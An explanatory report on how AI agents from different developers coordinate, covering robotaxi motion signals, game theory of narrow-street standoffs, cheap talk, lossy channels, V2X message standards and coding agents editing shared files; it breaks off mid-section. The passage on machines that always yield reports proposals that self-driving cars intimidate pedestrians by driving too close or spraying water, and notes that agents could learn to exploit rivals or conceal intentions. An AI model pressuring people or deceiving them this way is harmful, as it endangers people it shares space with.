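# Implicit Signalling and Explicit Protocols for Coordination Among AI Agents from Different Developers

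## What implicit signals and explicit protocols are

An AI agent, such as a driverless taxi or a language model that edits a company's code, is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal someone gave it. Agents from different developers increasingly work in the same places. When two of them need the same stretch of road or the same lines of a program, they have to settle who does what, which they can do in two broad ways. In implicit signalling, agents coordinate through actions that others observe and interpret, without sending messages for the purpose. An explicit protocol is a published set of message formats and rules that machines use to state facts, requests or intentions to each other. Examples are the V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") radio standards for road traffic and two protocols for software: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools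 and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to describe themselves and pass tasks to each other. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of language-model agents, treats MCP and A2A as the beginnings of an infrastructure for open agent ecosystems.

### Two cars and one gap

Two driverless cars from different companies may meet head-on in a residential street where parked cars on both sides leave room for only one vehicle. They are heterogeneous agents, meaning agents from different developers, with different models, software or aims. One car has to wait by a driveway or back up while the other goes through. Either car can go first, as long as both act on the same order.

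*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) describes a space-sharing conflict as a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. The definition relies on an observer's inference because neither road user has access to the other's intentions, and each car has only the information its sensors pick up.

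A car's position and speed can both signal what it will do. A car that has passed its last chance to pull in can hardly do anything but continue or reverse. In the field studies that Markkula and colleagues collect, speeding up or not slowing down indicates that a road user will go first, and early, clearly visible braking indicates yielding. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review, reports advancing, slowing early and stopping short as common "movement gestures".

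Hesitation is harder to read. A car that creeps forward may be about to take the gap, or its sensors may need a better angle past a parked van. Markkula and colleagues list advancing for a better view as a separate behaviour. Vehicles that approach pedestrians slowly while yielding can also be harder to understand, according to *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Human drivers clear up some of this ambiguity with a look. A driverless car mostly cannot, because its sensors do not visibly turn towards what they detect, so its movement has to provide nearly all of the implicit signal.

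Engineers can design that movement, or add signals to it, to show intent. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) mentions exaggerated trajectories, gaze cues, lights, visual displays and augmented-reality overlays among the techniques roboticists have tried.

The measure of success here is legibility: how quickly and confidently an observer can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. The definition comes from Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, who model the observer with Bayes' rule. Write G for a possible goal and ξ for the movement so far:

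P(G | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | G) · P(G)

After watching the movement, the observer gives each goal a probability proportional to how likely the movement would be if that were the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand. To calculate the likelihood of the movement, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient motion. They measure each trajectory's inefficiency, for example by its length, and its probability falls exponentially as inefficiency rises. A goal therefore gains probability when the movement so far lies on an efficient route to it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) turns this idea into a running score based on the probability assigned to the true goal at each moment, with extra weight on the early moments.

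The narrow street can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the oncoming car is equally likely to yield or go first, and it then slows to walking pace. If 80% of yielding cars slow down like this, but so do 60% of cars that are about to go first, because the street is tight, the probability that the car is yielding rises only from 50% to 57%. Suppose instead that the car stops early and tucks in beside the kerb, as 30% of yielding cars do and 1% of the others. The probability then rises to 97%.

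Tucking in that early may look odd, as legible motion generally can. Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish legibility from predictability, which is how well a movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. In their example, a robot hand reaches for one of two objects. The straight path is predictable but leaves the target unclear for a while, whereas an arc that bends away from the wrong object reveals the target at once. In their user studies, however, motion that strayed too far from the expected path confused people and lowered their confidence.

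### Why behaviour needs a convention

The calculation above works only if the observer's percentages are right for the car in front of it. Dragan and Srinivasa describe finding the cost function that each observer expects as a key challenge, and they had a single robot and a human watcher in mind. With two developers, each car can misjudge the other. Suppose one company trained its software on human drivers, only 10% of whom slow to walking pace when they are about to go first. That software would put the chance of yielding at 89% when the correct figure was 57%, and might well send its car into the gap. If the other company's cars slow down for every narrow street, whether or not they then yield, the two cars could meet in the middle.

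Behaviour has no fixed meaning of its own, so both sides need a convention to interpret it. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only because all parties expect it. Driving on the right is the usual example; driving on the left would work just as well if everybody did it. Markkula and colleagues use the linguists' term "common ground" for the shared frame of reference that road users need to interpret each other. Much depends on it, because the same signal can have several meanings. In their list of observed behaviours, drivers flash their headlights to indicate that they will go first, to let another driver go first, and to press a slower car in front.

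When agents misread each other's signals, they may deadlock, with each waiting for another and none proceeding. Two cars can deadlock because both are cautious and yield, or because both are assertive and drive nose to nose into the gap, where each waits for the other to reverse. In October 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla blocked one another in Austin, Texas, in what Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls the first three-way showdown on film.

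### What a message could add

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications, sorts V2X messages by content. Some give a vehicle's own position, speed and heading, or warn of a hazard. Others report objects the vehicle's sensors have detected. Another class carries planned trajectories, commitments to a manoeuvre and requests for coordination.

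On the narrow street, the first sort would add little, because each car can already measure the other's position and speed. A list of detected objects could matter more, because one car may have a cyclist or a queue of traffic behind it that the other's sensors cannot detect, and this would determine which car can reverse. The plan itself would be the most useful thing to share. Before its wheels turn, one car could send a message that it will back into the driveway on its left, and the other could confirm that it will then go through. Behaviour can only hint at a plan once the car has begun to carry it out, and by then the car has used up some of its room to manoeuvre.

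Hu and colleagues stress, however, that coordinated action still depends on how the receiving planning software uses the message. Both cars also need compatible radios and the same message format. Explicit protocols therefore depend on a convention, as implicit signals do, but the convention is written down.

### Cases between signal and message

Researchers disagree on what counts as implicit communication. Markkula and colleagues call a road user's behaviour implicit if it signals something and also affects that road user's own movement or perception, and explicit if it only signals. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021), a study of learning agents, adopts older definitions based on whether the sender communicates deliberately, but for its experiments it uses a more practical test of whether the information arrives as an observed position or over a dedicated channel.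 Hu and colleagues classify turn indicators and brake lights as implicit because the observer has to infer intent from something it sees, although turn indicators are explicit under Markkula and colleagues' definition.

It helps to ask three smaller questions about any signal: whether its purpose is to inform, whether somebody has fixed its meaning in advance, and whether a particular recipient can answer it. A turn indicator exists to inform, and traffic rules fix its meaning. Anyone with eyes or a camera can pick it up, with no radio and no agreement between manufacturers. But nobody can reply to it, and its whole vocabulary is left and right. It is close to a very small explicit protocol, and on the narrow street it is nearly useless, since both cars are going straight on. (A car might indicate towards the kerb to show that it is pulling in. That would be a new convention built from an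 old signal.)

A text display on the outside of a car has the opposite strengths. It can show almost any message, including "go ahead". But no message format ties the words to what the car will do, another car would have to read them by camera and interpret them, and everyone in view sees them. On this last problem, *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* advises that when several pedestrians are present and the situation is ambiguous, vehicles should either direct the signal at one person or show no signal and let pedestrians judge by the vehicle's movement.

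### Two coding agents and one file

The same situation occurs in software. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two developers who each give a request to their own coding agent. One wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants the option of descending order. Both agents rewrite the same call to the sorting function. Each version works when tested alone, but the two conflict when someone combines them. A single call could meet both requests, but each agent has seen only its own.

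The sorting call plays the same role as the gap between the parked cars. An agent can send and read implicit signals here too. It can go through the history of changes, infer what another contributor is trying to achieve, and write code that leaves room for it. Or it can communicate explicitly by messaging the other contributor or opening an issue, a public note attached to the project. Mediratta and colleagues divide implicit from explicit coordination along these lines.

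The comparison with cars fails in two ways. The cars can observe each other continuously, whereas coding agents may work at the same time on separate copies, so neither can see what the other is doing until the copies are merged. Mediratta and colleagues therefore treat what each agent can see of the other's work as one of the conditions to vary in their tests, along with the order of work, the means of communication and the rule for combining the results. Failures in code can also be harder to notice. Everyone behind two blocked cars can see the problem, but if one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list and the other writes a caller that expects a dictionary, a different data structure, the edits merge without an error and the program fails when it runs. Coding agents can also deadlock if each waits for the other to define the interface between their parts, but that might be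 better than an undetected mismatch because somebody would notice.

In software, a record left in a shared file, like the headlight flash, falls between an implicit signal and an explicit protocol. In some of their tests, Mediratta and colleagues give the agents one file for written updates. A line announcing a new "descending" option is a message because its purpose is to inform, even if the writer does not know who will read it. The altered sorting code is only a trace of work done, and a reader has to infer its purpose. The short description that accompanies a change in the project's history lies between the two. A shared file becomes an explicit protocol only once someone publishes a format for the entries and a rule for when agents must read them.

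### Why separate developers make it harder

A company that runs a single fleet can solve the narrow-street problem by installing a rule in every car, such as "the northbound vehicle goes first", which becomes a convention the same day. Each car could also predict the other by running its own planning software from the other's position. If that failed, a dispatcher at headquarters could choose which car goes first. A company's team of software agents has similar advantages. Qi and colleagues describe teams in which agents take specialised roles and work through structured communication under a common orchestration. In the sorting example, a central planner with access to both requests would ask for the combined call.

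When two robotaxis belong to different companies, nobody has the authority to install the rule in both, and neither car can run the other's software. The companies' interests also differ slightly, because each wants its own passenger to arrive first. Experience with human drivers may not carry over to these encounters. Herger points out that robotaxis trained to cope with erratic people now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way.

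Mediratta and colleagues reject a central planner above all the developers as impractical for large software projects. The planner would have to gather requests from thousands of people before any work began, and it would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. They call such settings "multi-agent by necessity" because the requests arise separately, so there is no common plan to divide up.

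Agents can be heterogeneous to different degrees, which affects how to interpret the experiments. Two robotaxis may differ in sensors, software, training and commercial aims. Two coding agents may run on the same model and differ only in whom they serve, as when Mediratta and colleagues pair two copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Such a test isolates the effect of separate requests and knowledge, and excludes any problems different designs might add.

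The evidence on signals and protocols comes from several fields, and each kind supports different conclusions. Proofs show what a signal or message can achieve, given assumptions about what the agents know and want. Written standards define what machines could tell each other, but not whether any machine does. Road studies measure how observers interpret real or simulated movement, but most of the observers are people, and a vehicle's camera and planner may interpret the same braking differently. Experiments with language-model agents offer the most direct comparison available because researchers can switch a message channel on and off while keeping the task the same, though the tasks are small and artificial. Incident reports from actual streets record failures without counting the encounters that went smoothly, so they show that deadlocks happen but are weak evidence of how often. Security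 tests show what a false or missing message can do, usually with an attacker the researchers designed. Adoption records show how long companies and governments took to equip vehicles with V2X, and how much of the delay came from radio hardware and regulation that software agents do not need.

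## What theory says a signal or a message can achieve

### The narrow street as a game of chicken

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They would call the narrow street a game of chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose each car must go or yield without knowing the other's choice. The invented payoffs below measure how well each car's passenger does, with car A's payoff first.

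| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Car A yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A car that yields while the other goes still receives a payoff of 1, because it gets through afterwards. If both yield, neither moves, and if both go, they collide.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The street has two obvious ones: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. Nothing in the payoffs favours either, so two cars that have never met have no reason to expect the same one. In a third equilibrium, both cars choose at random. If B goes with probability p, A's average payoffs are:

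Going: −10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 13p

Yielding: 1p + 0(1 − p) = p

A's two actions have equal payoffs when p = 3/14, or about 21%, and the same is true for B. Both cars then yield in (11/14)², or 62%, of encounters, and both go in (3/14)², or 5%. One goes while the other waits in only the remaining third. Each car's average payoff is 0.21, less than it would get by always yielding to a car that always goes.

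A higher collision penalty replaces crashes with deadlocks. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 10, each car goes with a probability of 0.3%. Both go in about nine encounters per million, and both yield in 99.4% of encounters. The lecture notes *Correlated equilibrium* contain a similar traffic game with a penalty of 100, in which both players stop 98% of the time.

Real cars choose repeatedly as they approach each other. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides the road into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both road users advance by one square or two. Losing time lowers each one's payoff a little, and a collision lowers it a lot. The paper solves the game from the last turn backwards, using the value of each turn as the payoff for the turn before. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara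 and Fox, 2022) reports that, in this model, two road users at equal distances become more likely to yield as they get closer, but some chance of collision always remains. If a collision would hurt one side more, that side yields more often, which gives drivers a selfish reason to buy heavy vehicles.

In the model, cars can signal only through their position, and they cannot stop, because even the slower choice moves a car forward. The model can therefore represent a collision between two cars but not a standoff.

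### Breaking the tie

Standoffs are easiest to explain when both cars run the same program. Suppose the program has no random element and the cars face each other at equal distances. Each receives the mirror image of the other's inputs, so both take the same action and their new positions mirror each other too. This repeats at every step, so the cars never act differently. Adding a timer does not help, because under a rule such as "wait two seconds, then go unless the other car is moving", both cars wait two seconds, start, detect each other, stop and begin again.

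Random waiting breaks the symmetry. Suppose each car waits for a random time between zero and four seconds, and a car needs 0.4 seconds to notice that the other has started. The two waits differ by less than 0.4 seconds in 19% of attempts, and then the cars stop and draw again. Three failures in a row happen less than 1% of the time. If the cars draw from a range of eight seconds instead, clashes fall to about 10% of attempts, but the average wait grows. Early Ethernet networks did the same when two computers transmitted on one cable at once, and doubled the range of waits after each repeated clash.

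Cars from different developers rarely behave identically, so small differences in timing may settle some encounters by accident. But random waiting is fair only if both cars draw their waiting times from the same range. If one company's cars wait up to one second and another's up to four, the first company's cars start first seven times in eight. The second company then has a reason to shorten its waits, and as both ranges shrink, the clashes return.

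A shared coin does better than two separate ones. Suppose both cars see the same fair coin flip, and A goes on heads and B goes on tails. They never collide or deadlock, and each earns 3 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2 instead of 0.21. Neither gains by ignoring the coin. A car that should yield would get −10 instead of 1 by going, and a car that should go would get 0 instead of 3 by yielding.

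Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, trace the idea to a 1974 article by Robert Aumann. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, describes the coin as a trusted mediator that can recommend behaviour but cannot enforce it. A traffic light plays the same role at a junction. People seem willing to follow a mediator's recommendations, and a vast majority of subjects did so in the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review.

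On a street without a traffic light, any difference that both drivers can observe may replace the coin, such as which car is heading north or uphill. The drivers still need to agree in advance on which difference counts and whom it favours.

### How a signal gets its meaning

The philosopher David Lewis asked in *Convention* (1969) how signals could acquire meanings without a prior verbal agreement. In his simplest signalling game, a sender observes which of two equally likely situations holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, then takes one of two actions. Both earn 1 if the action suits the situation and 0 otherwise, so their interests coincide.

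On the street, the situations might be "I will yield" and "I will go", and the signals might be one flash of the headlights or two. The sender has four possible rules for choosing a signal, and the receiver has four for responding. Two of the sixteen combinations always succeed. A single flash means "I will yield" in one and "I will go" in the other. Two more always fail because the sender and receiver use opposite codes. The other twelve succeed half the time because either the signal never varies or the receiver ignores it.

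Separate developers can choose different codes that work equally well. Two companies could each test their cars against copies of themselves, settle on a perfect code and record no failures. With two situations and two signals, there are two perfect codes, so if each company had picked one by chance, their cars would have an even chance of misunderstanding every signal when they met. There are six perfect codes for three situations and three signals, and 24 for four of each, so agreement by luck quickly becomes unlikely. Zero-shot coordination methods try to lead independent developers to the same code. A published protocol specifies which code to use, so agreement does not depend on luck.

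Language-model agents can exchange far more than two signals, but that alone does not give them a common way of working. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one agent splits a task into parts while another expects everyone to debate and then merge their answers. Either method would work if all the agents followed it. The paper proves, within its mathematical model, that richer communication is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable coordination. Its remedy is to keep a controlled amount of randomness in each agent's choices, which under certain conditions leaves only one stable combination of choices. This raised scores on reasoning and planning tests by 4.3 or 8.5 percentage points, depending on the version, but it relies on one operator adjusting all the agents, which companies that share only a street cannot do.

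### Messages that cost nothing

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Whether the receiver should believe such a message depends on what the sender would gain by lying. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the common view that communication generally leads to efficient results and the common view that nobody should ever believe cheap talk.

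On the narrow street, a message from only one car is believable. If A announces "I will go" and B believes it, B does best to yield, and A then does best to go, as announced. A would not send this message while planning to yield, because it would lead B to wait too, and a yielding car earns 0 if the other also waits but 1 if the other goes.

Coordination is harder when both parties can talk, because each would like to be the one that announces "I will go". Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied this problem for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that when the parties behave alike and have even a small conflict of interest, talk helps them coordinate, but never completely.

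With the chicken payoffs, one round of talk raises the average payoff from 0.21 to 0.83. Both cars announce "go" or "yield" at the same moment. If the announcements differ, the cars act on them, and if they match, the cars fall back on the random choice described earlier. In equilibrium each car announces "go" 78% of the time, so the announcements differ in 34% of encounters. Further rounds of talk add less and less. However many there are, the average payoff stays below 1, and one car goes while the other yields in at most about 63% of encounters.

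A protocol can avoid this limit because its rules can treat the two cars differently. For example, each car could send a random 0 or 1 at the same moment. If the digits match, the northbound car goes first, and otherwise the southbound car does. Neither company can change the odds by choosing its car's digit, as long as the other car's digit is random and neither car can see the other's digit before sending its own. The messages still don't affect payoffs directly, but the agreed rule uses them as a shared coin flip, which returns the average payoff to 2.

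Cheap talk is less reliable for passing on private information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose one car, the sender, reports how urgent its journey is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and another car, the receiver, decides how much priority to give it. The receiver wants priority to match urgency, while the sender wants priority to be slightly higher than urgency, by a fixed amount b. If b is 0, the sender can truthfully report its exact urgency.

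If b is 0.1, exact reports are useless because every sender would add 0.1 and the receiver would expect it. The most informative language that still works has two words, one for urgency below 0.3 and one for anything above. A sender at exactly 0.3 would like a priority of 0.4. The first word gets it 0.15 and the second 0.65, which are equally far from 0.4, so it has no reason to prefer either. Senders on each side of 0.3 prefer the word that is true of them. Once b reaches 0.25, no informative language works. These figures assume that losses rise with the square of the error. Two robotaxi companies could therefore design an "urgency" field with a hundred levels that conveys only one usable distinction, or none.

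### Actions that cost something

A signal can be more convincing if sending it falsely would leave the sender worse off. Creeping into the gap is such a signal. A car that will go first has to cover those metres anyway, whereas one that will yield would have to reverse over them. Creeping also carries some risk of collision, which a car that will yield has no reason to accept.

Creeping forward also changes what the sender will want to do next. Before moving, car A does better by going only if it thinks the chance of B going is below 3/14, or 21%. Suppose A has now crept far enough that it would lose 2 points by backing out. Going is then better up to 5/14, or 36%. If A would lose more than 11 points by backing out, it would do better to go whatever B did, and the commitment would be complete. An ordinary creep therefore commits A only in part. B should take it more seriously than a message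 that doesn't change A's payoffs, but A may still back out. If both cars creep at once, each increases its own penalty for backing out, and they can end up nose to nose.

Simulations suggest that both kinds of signal are useful even to selfish road users. In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling (2024) simulated a vehicle trying to change lanes in front of another. The joining vehicle did not know whether the other driver was attentive, or would tailgate if the move was unwelcome. In one set of 30,000 encounters, it knew only how common each type of driver was. In a second set it also read the other vehicle's acceleration, and in a third it could receive explicit signals such as eye contact and gestures. Communication raised the average payoff of both vehicles.

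Reading acceleration brought most of the gain when each vehicle knew the other's physical limits and preferences, but explicit signals brought most of it when each had to assume that the other resembled itself. The second case is closer to a meeting between two developers' cars. In that case, communication also encouraged risk. Near misses rose by 17% while crashes fell by 36%, although there were only about a dozen crashes in each set. Bitar and colleagues also fixed how honest the signals were. An attentive, cooperative driver made a friendly gesture 80% of the time, and an attentive, hostile one made a threatening gesture just as often. The simulation therefore shows that mostly honest signals are worth reading, but not whether drivers would stay honest if they could gain by lying.

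### Inferring a goal from part of a path

Even an honest movement is useful only if the observer understands it in time. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, turn the Bayesian inference behind legibility into a formula that a robot can calculate. In principle the observer would have to consider every way in which the robot could finish its journey. They simplify the problem by considering only the cheapest:

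P(G | ξ) ∝ exp(−[C(ξ) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) · P(G)

Here S is the starting point, Q is the present position and ξ is the path between them. C(ξ) is the cost of that path, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching goal G from a given point. The expression in square brackets is the detour, which is the extra cost of reaching G by way of this path instead of by the best route from S. The probability of a goal falls as its detour grows.

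Suppose the street widens just before the parked cars. A waiting bay and the entrance to the gap are both 8 metres ahead of the car, with the bay 3 metres to its left and the entrance 3 metres to its right. Cost is distance in metres, and both goals are equally likely at first. For simplicity, the car can turn on the spot. The car's goal is to wait in the bay.

If the car takes the straight line to the bay, then after moving 2 metres forward it has made no detour if its goal is the bay and a detour of 0.67 metres if its goal is the gap. The observer gives the bay a probability of 66%. If the car instead swings left at once, so that it is 2 metres forward and 2 metres to the left, it has made a detour of only 0.37 metres if its goal is the bay but 2.09 metres if its goal is the gap, and the probability of the bay rises to 85%.

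The straight line is the most efficient path because it adds no detour to the real goal. Legibility depends on how much larger the detour to the wrong goal is than the detour to the real one. A car can increase that difference by moving away from the wrong goal, even if this takes it slightly off the best route to the real goal.

The formula works poorly when the swing is extreme. A car 4 metres to the left after 2 metres of forward progress would have overshot the bay sideways, yet the calculated probability that it is heading for the bay rises to 96%. The formula compares only the listed goals, whereas a person might wonder whether the car was heading for either. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a path may stray from the efficient one. Within that limit, exaggeration made motion significantly more legible to novice users.

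Legible motion also assumes that the sender wants the observer to guess its intention correctly. A car that is going to yield benefits from a correct guess, because it gains nothing if the other car waits too. But a car that hopes to go first and would back down if challenged is better off hiding its willingness to yield.

### Messages that may not arrive

Radio messages can get lost, and no number of confirmations fully solves this problem, as a result about two generals shows. The generals, on opposite hills, will win if they attack together, but either will be destroyed if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy in the valley may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn, but he cannot rely on the plan until he hears that the proposal arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. The second general then cannot be sure that his confirmation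 arrived, so he needs a confirmation in turn, and so on.

No cleverer exchange would work. Suppose a plan makes both generals attack after a finite number of deliveries and never makes one attack alone. Take the shortest exchange after which both attack. The sender of its last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other general must therefore attack even without that message, or the first would sometimes attack alone. Both would then attack after a shorter exchange, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. The only exception is a plan under which they attack without any messages.

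The generals lack common knowledge of the plan, which would require that each knows the plan, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds one level. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that no exchange over a channel that may lose messages can create common knowledge of anything that was not common knowledge already.

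In practice, engineers accept less than certainty. If a channel loses one message in ten, independently each time, a car that sends three copies of a message will lose all three once in a thousand attempts on average. Engineers can also arrange the task so that a lost message causes delay instead of damage. On the street, the northbound car could send "I will wait" and then wait, while the southbound car goes only if it receives the message. If the message is lost, both cars wait and earn 0, but they don't collide. With one message in ten lost, the average payoff is 1.8, compared with 2 for the shared coin. The generals can't use this approach, because neither can safely act alone.

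This can cause a deadlock, so the waiting car needs a rule for when its promise ends. It could put an expiry time in the message, if the two cars' clocks roughly agree and the southbound car has time to clear the gap. It can also watch whether the southbound car starts to move. If it does, the promise has probably arrived, so an implicit signal can confirm an explicit one.

### Machines that always yield

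A car that always waits when in doubt avoids collisions, but others can learn to exploit it. Millard-Ball (2018) makes this argument about pedestrians at crossings in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, a pedestrian in his model yields to a human driver, because the driver may be drunk or distracted, but walks out in front of a self-driving car, because the car will follow the law and stop.

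In the chicken game, anyone who meets a machine that is known to always yield can go and get a payoff of 3, while the machine gets 1. That may be tolerable in a single encounter, but on a busy street the machine has to yield repeatedly. Suppose a car needs six clear seconds to pass a crossing, and pedestrians arrive at random and step out without hesitating. If one arrives every two seconds on average, the car waits for an average of about 32 seconds. If one arrives every second, the average wait is more than six and a half minutes. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

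The argument applies to other machines too. If a rival company trained its cars to shorten journeys, they could learn that one make of car always backs down and exploit it, even if the company never planned this.

Camara and Fox reply that a machine should sometimes refuse to yield. With the payoffs above, it would have to refuse in more than 21% of encounters before others did better by giving way. If the other side lost 1,000 in a collision, refusing in just over 0.3% would be enough. But this threat works only if the machine would actually hit somebody, and Camara and Fox call deliberately provoking an occasional crash undesirable and unethical.

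They suggest milder penalties that the machine could impose more often. Proposals under debate include sounding the horn and spraying water at people who deliberately block the way, and they propose making pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by driving slightly too close. If the penalty takes only 1 point from the other side, the machine has to refuse to yield in more than 60% of encounters. The right frequency also depends on how people weigh delay against danger, which is hard to measure. Participants in one of the team's laboratory games treated a collision as no worse than about three seconds' delay, while those facing a virtual car would accept almost any delay to avoid one.

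To exploit a cautious machine, people must also be able to recognise it. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that while human-driven and self-driving cars share the road, a pedestrian who cannot tell them apart has to be careful with both. This protects a robotaxi only as long as it looks like an ordinary car, and a rival's software could learn to recognise it by its roof sensors. UC Santa Cruz reports that Millard-Ball expects the pedestrians' advantage to slow the adoption of self-driving cars in cities, but also thinks it could help to create neighbourhoods designed around walking.

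Between companies, the most promising way to deter pushing in may be to penalise it afterwards. Their cars meet repeatedly and record what happens, so a company could complain to a regulator or stop giving way to a rival whose cars never give way in return. If an explicit protocol required a digital signature on every message, the company would have a stronger case, because a signed promise to wait would be evidence that the sender could not easily deny if its car then pushed in.

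## What the written standards let machines tell each other

A signed promise to wait is useful only if the protocol has a message for making one. Two machines that need the same narrow street or shared file may need to claim it, state what they intend to do, make or withdraw a commitment, and break a tie if their claims conflict. Most standards now in use support only some of these steps, and a language from the 1990s supports more of them than the protocols today's software agents use.

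### The basic safety message

In the United States, a car with a V2X radio broadcasts a basic safety message about ten times a second to every receiver in range. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the content in a data dictionary called J2735, which gives every message the same core fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Count and temporary ID | A running number, and a random identifier that changes from time to time to protect privacy |
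| Time | Milliseconds since the start of the current minute |
| Position | Latitude, longitude and height, with an estimate of their accuracy |
| Gear | Neutral, park, forward or reverse |
| Speed | In steps of 0.02 metres per second |
| Heading | Direction of travel, in steps of 0.0125 degrees |
| Steering wheel | Its angle, in steps of 1.5 degrees |
| Acceleration | Forwards, sideways and vertical, plus how fast the car is turning |
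| Brakes | Which wheels are braking, and the state of the anti-lock brakes, traction control and stability control |
| Size | Width and length in centimetres |

An optional second part can add a record of the recent path, a prediction of the path ahead, a warning of hard braking and the state of the lights, including the turn indicators. The path prediction consists of a curve radius and a confidence level, so it can represent a bend but not a plan to stop.

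The core fields describe the car at the moment of sending. That is enough to warn a car that the vehicle two ahead is braking in an emergency, even when a lorry between them blocks the car's sensors. On the narrow street, two stopped cars would each send about 600 messages a minute, all with a speed of zero and the brakes on.

The gear field would probably help most. It changes when a car shifts into reverse, before the car moves. The reversing lights are at the back, where an oncoming car cannot detect them. But the oncoming car still has to infer the plan from the gear, so the radio only makes an implicit signal easier to detect.

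Europe's equivalent, the cooperative awareness message, has similar content. Vehicles send it between one and ten times a second, more often when their speed, position or direction is changing quickly.

### Traffic lights, maps and hazards

Roadside equipment sends its own messages. A signal phase and timing message gives the current state of each signal at a junction and the earliest and latest times at which it may change. A map message describes the lanes and identifies the signal that controls each one. A car finds its lane in the map message, looks up the signal in the timing message, and can then calculate whether it will arrive on green. The latest specification for services of this kind from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, is *Infrastructure Services; Release 2* (April 2026).

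J2735 also lets a bus or an ambulance request priority from a junction's controller. The controller can report whether it has granted or rejected the request, and the vehicle can cancel it. The request is a claim on a shared resource, and it works because one machine controls the junction, which is not the case on the narrow street.

European vehicles report hazards in a decentralised environmental notification message (DENM). The sender can set how long the warning stays valid and cancel it early. Another vehicle can contradict the warning if it finds the road clear. Either car on the narrow street could send an accurate warning about a stationary vehicle, but that would not end the standoff. ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) points out that a DENM signals an event but does not propose an action.

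### From announcing to negotiating

The ETSI study uses an SAE scheme with four classes of cooperation. In status-sharing, vehicles report current conditions, and in intent-sharing they also report what they plan to do. In agreement-seeking, at least two vehicles accept a joint plan before carrying it out. The fourth class, prescriptive cooperation, covers instructions from an authorised party, such as police clearing a corridor. Awareness and hazard messages belong to the first class, which ETSI calls "day 1 functionality". The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a European industry group, places intention sharing, negotiation and manoeuvre coordination "beyond day 2" in its roadmap.

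Work on the later classes has been slow. A search report in the European Patent Office's *Maneuver Coordination Service in Vehicular Networks* (2023) cites a January 2018 ETSI working-group paper on the subject. Three years after that paper, in *AutoMCM*, Mizutani, Tsukada and Esaki (2021) still found that V2X applications mainly shared information, and they designed their own protocol for coordinating plans. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) also wrote their own intent messages, as custom content for V2X radios already on sale. Each message gave upper and lower limits for the car's future speed and acceleration.

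In March 2023, SAE became the first of the two bodies to publish a standard, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), known as J3186. It covers messages between vehicles, and its description left the corresponding message types to be added to J2735 later. ETSI's study followed in April 2024. It compares formats from French, German and European research projects and prepares the ground for a technical specification, but it contains no binding requirements for manufacturers to build to. Researchers are still testing the idea. In May 2026, *Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (Nichting, Lobig and colleagues, 2026) presented an implementation in which ordinary vehicles, public transport and emergency vehicles exchange manoeuvre coordination messages.

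### The narrow street under ETSI's proposal

Suppose car A is heading north and car B south, and both have stopped just short of the gap. Under ETSI's basic method, each car regularly broadcasts a reference trajectory, the path and timing it currently plans to follow. Reference trajectories must not conflict, so both end before the gap. A can add a requested trajectory, the path it would take if B made room. Here, that path runs through the gap and over the spot where B has stopped.

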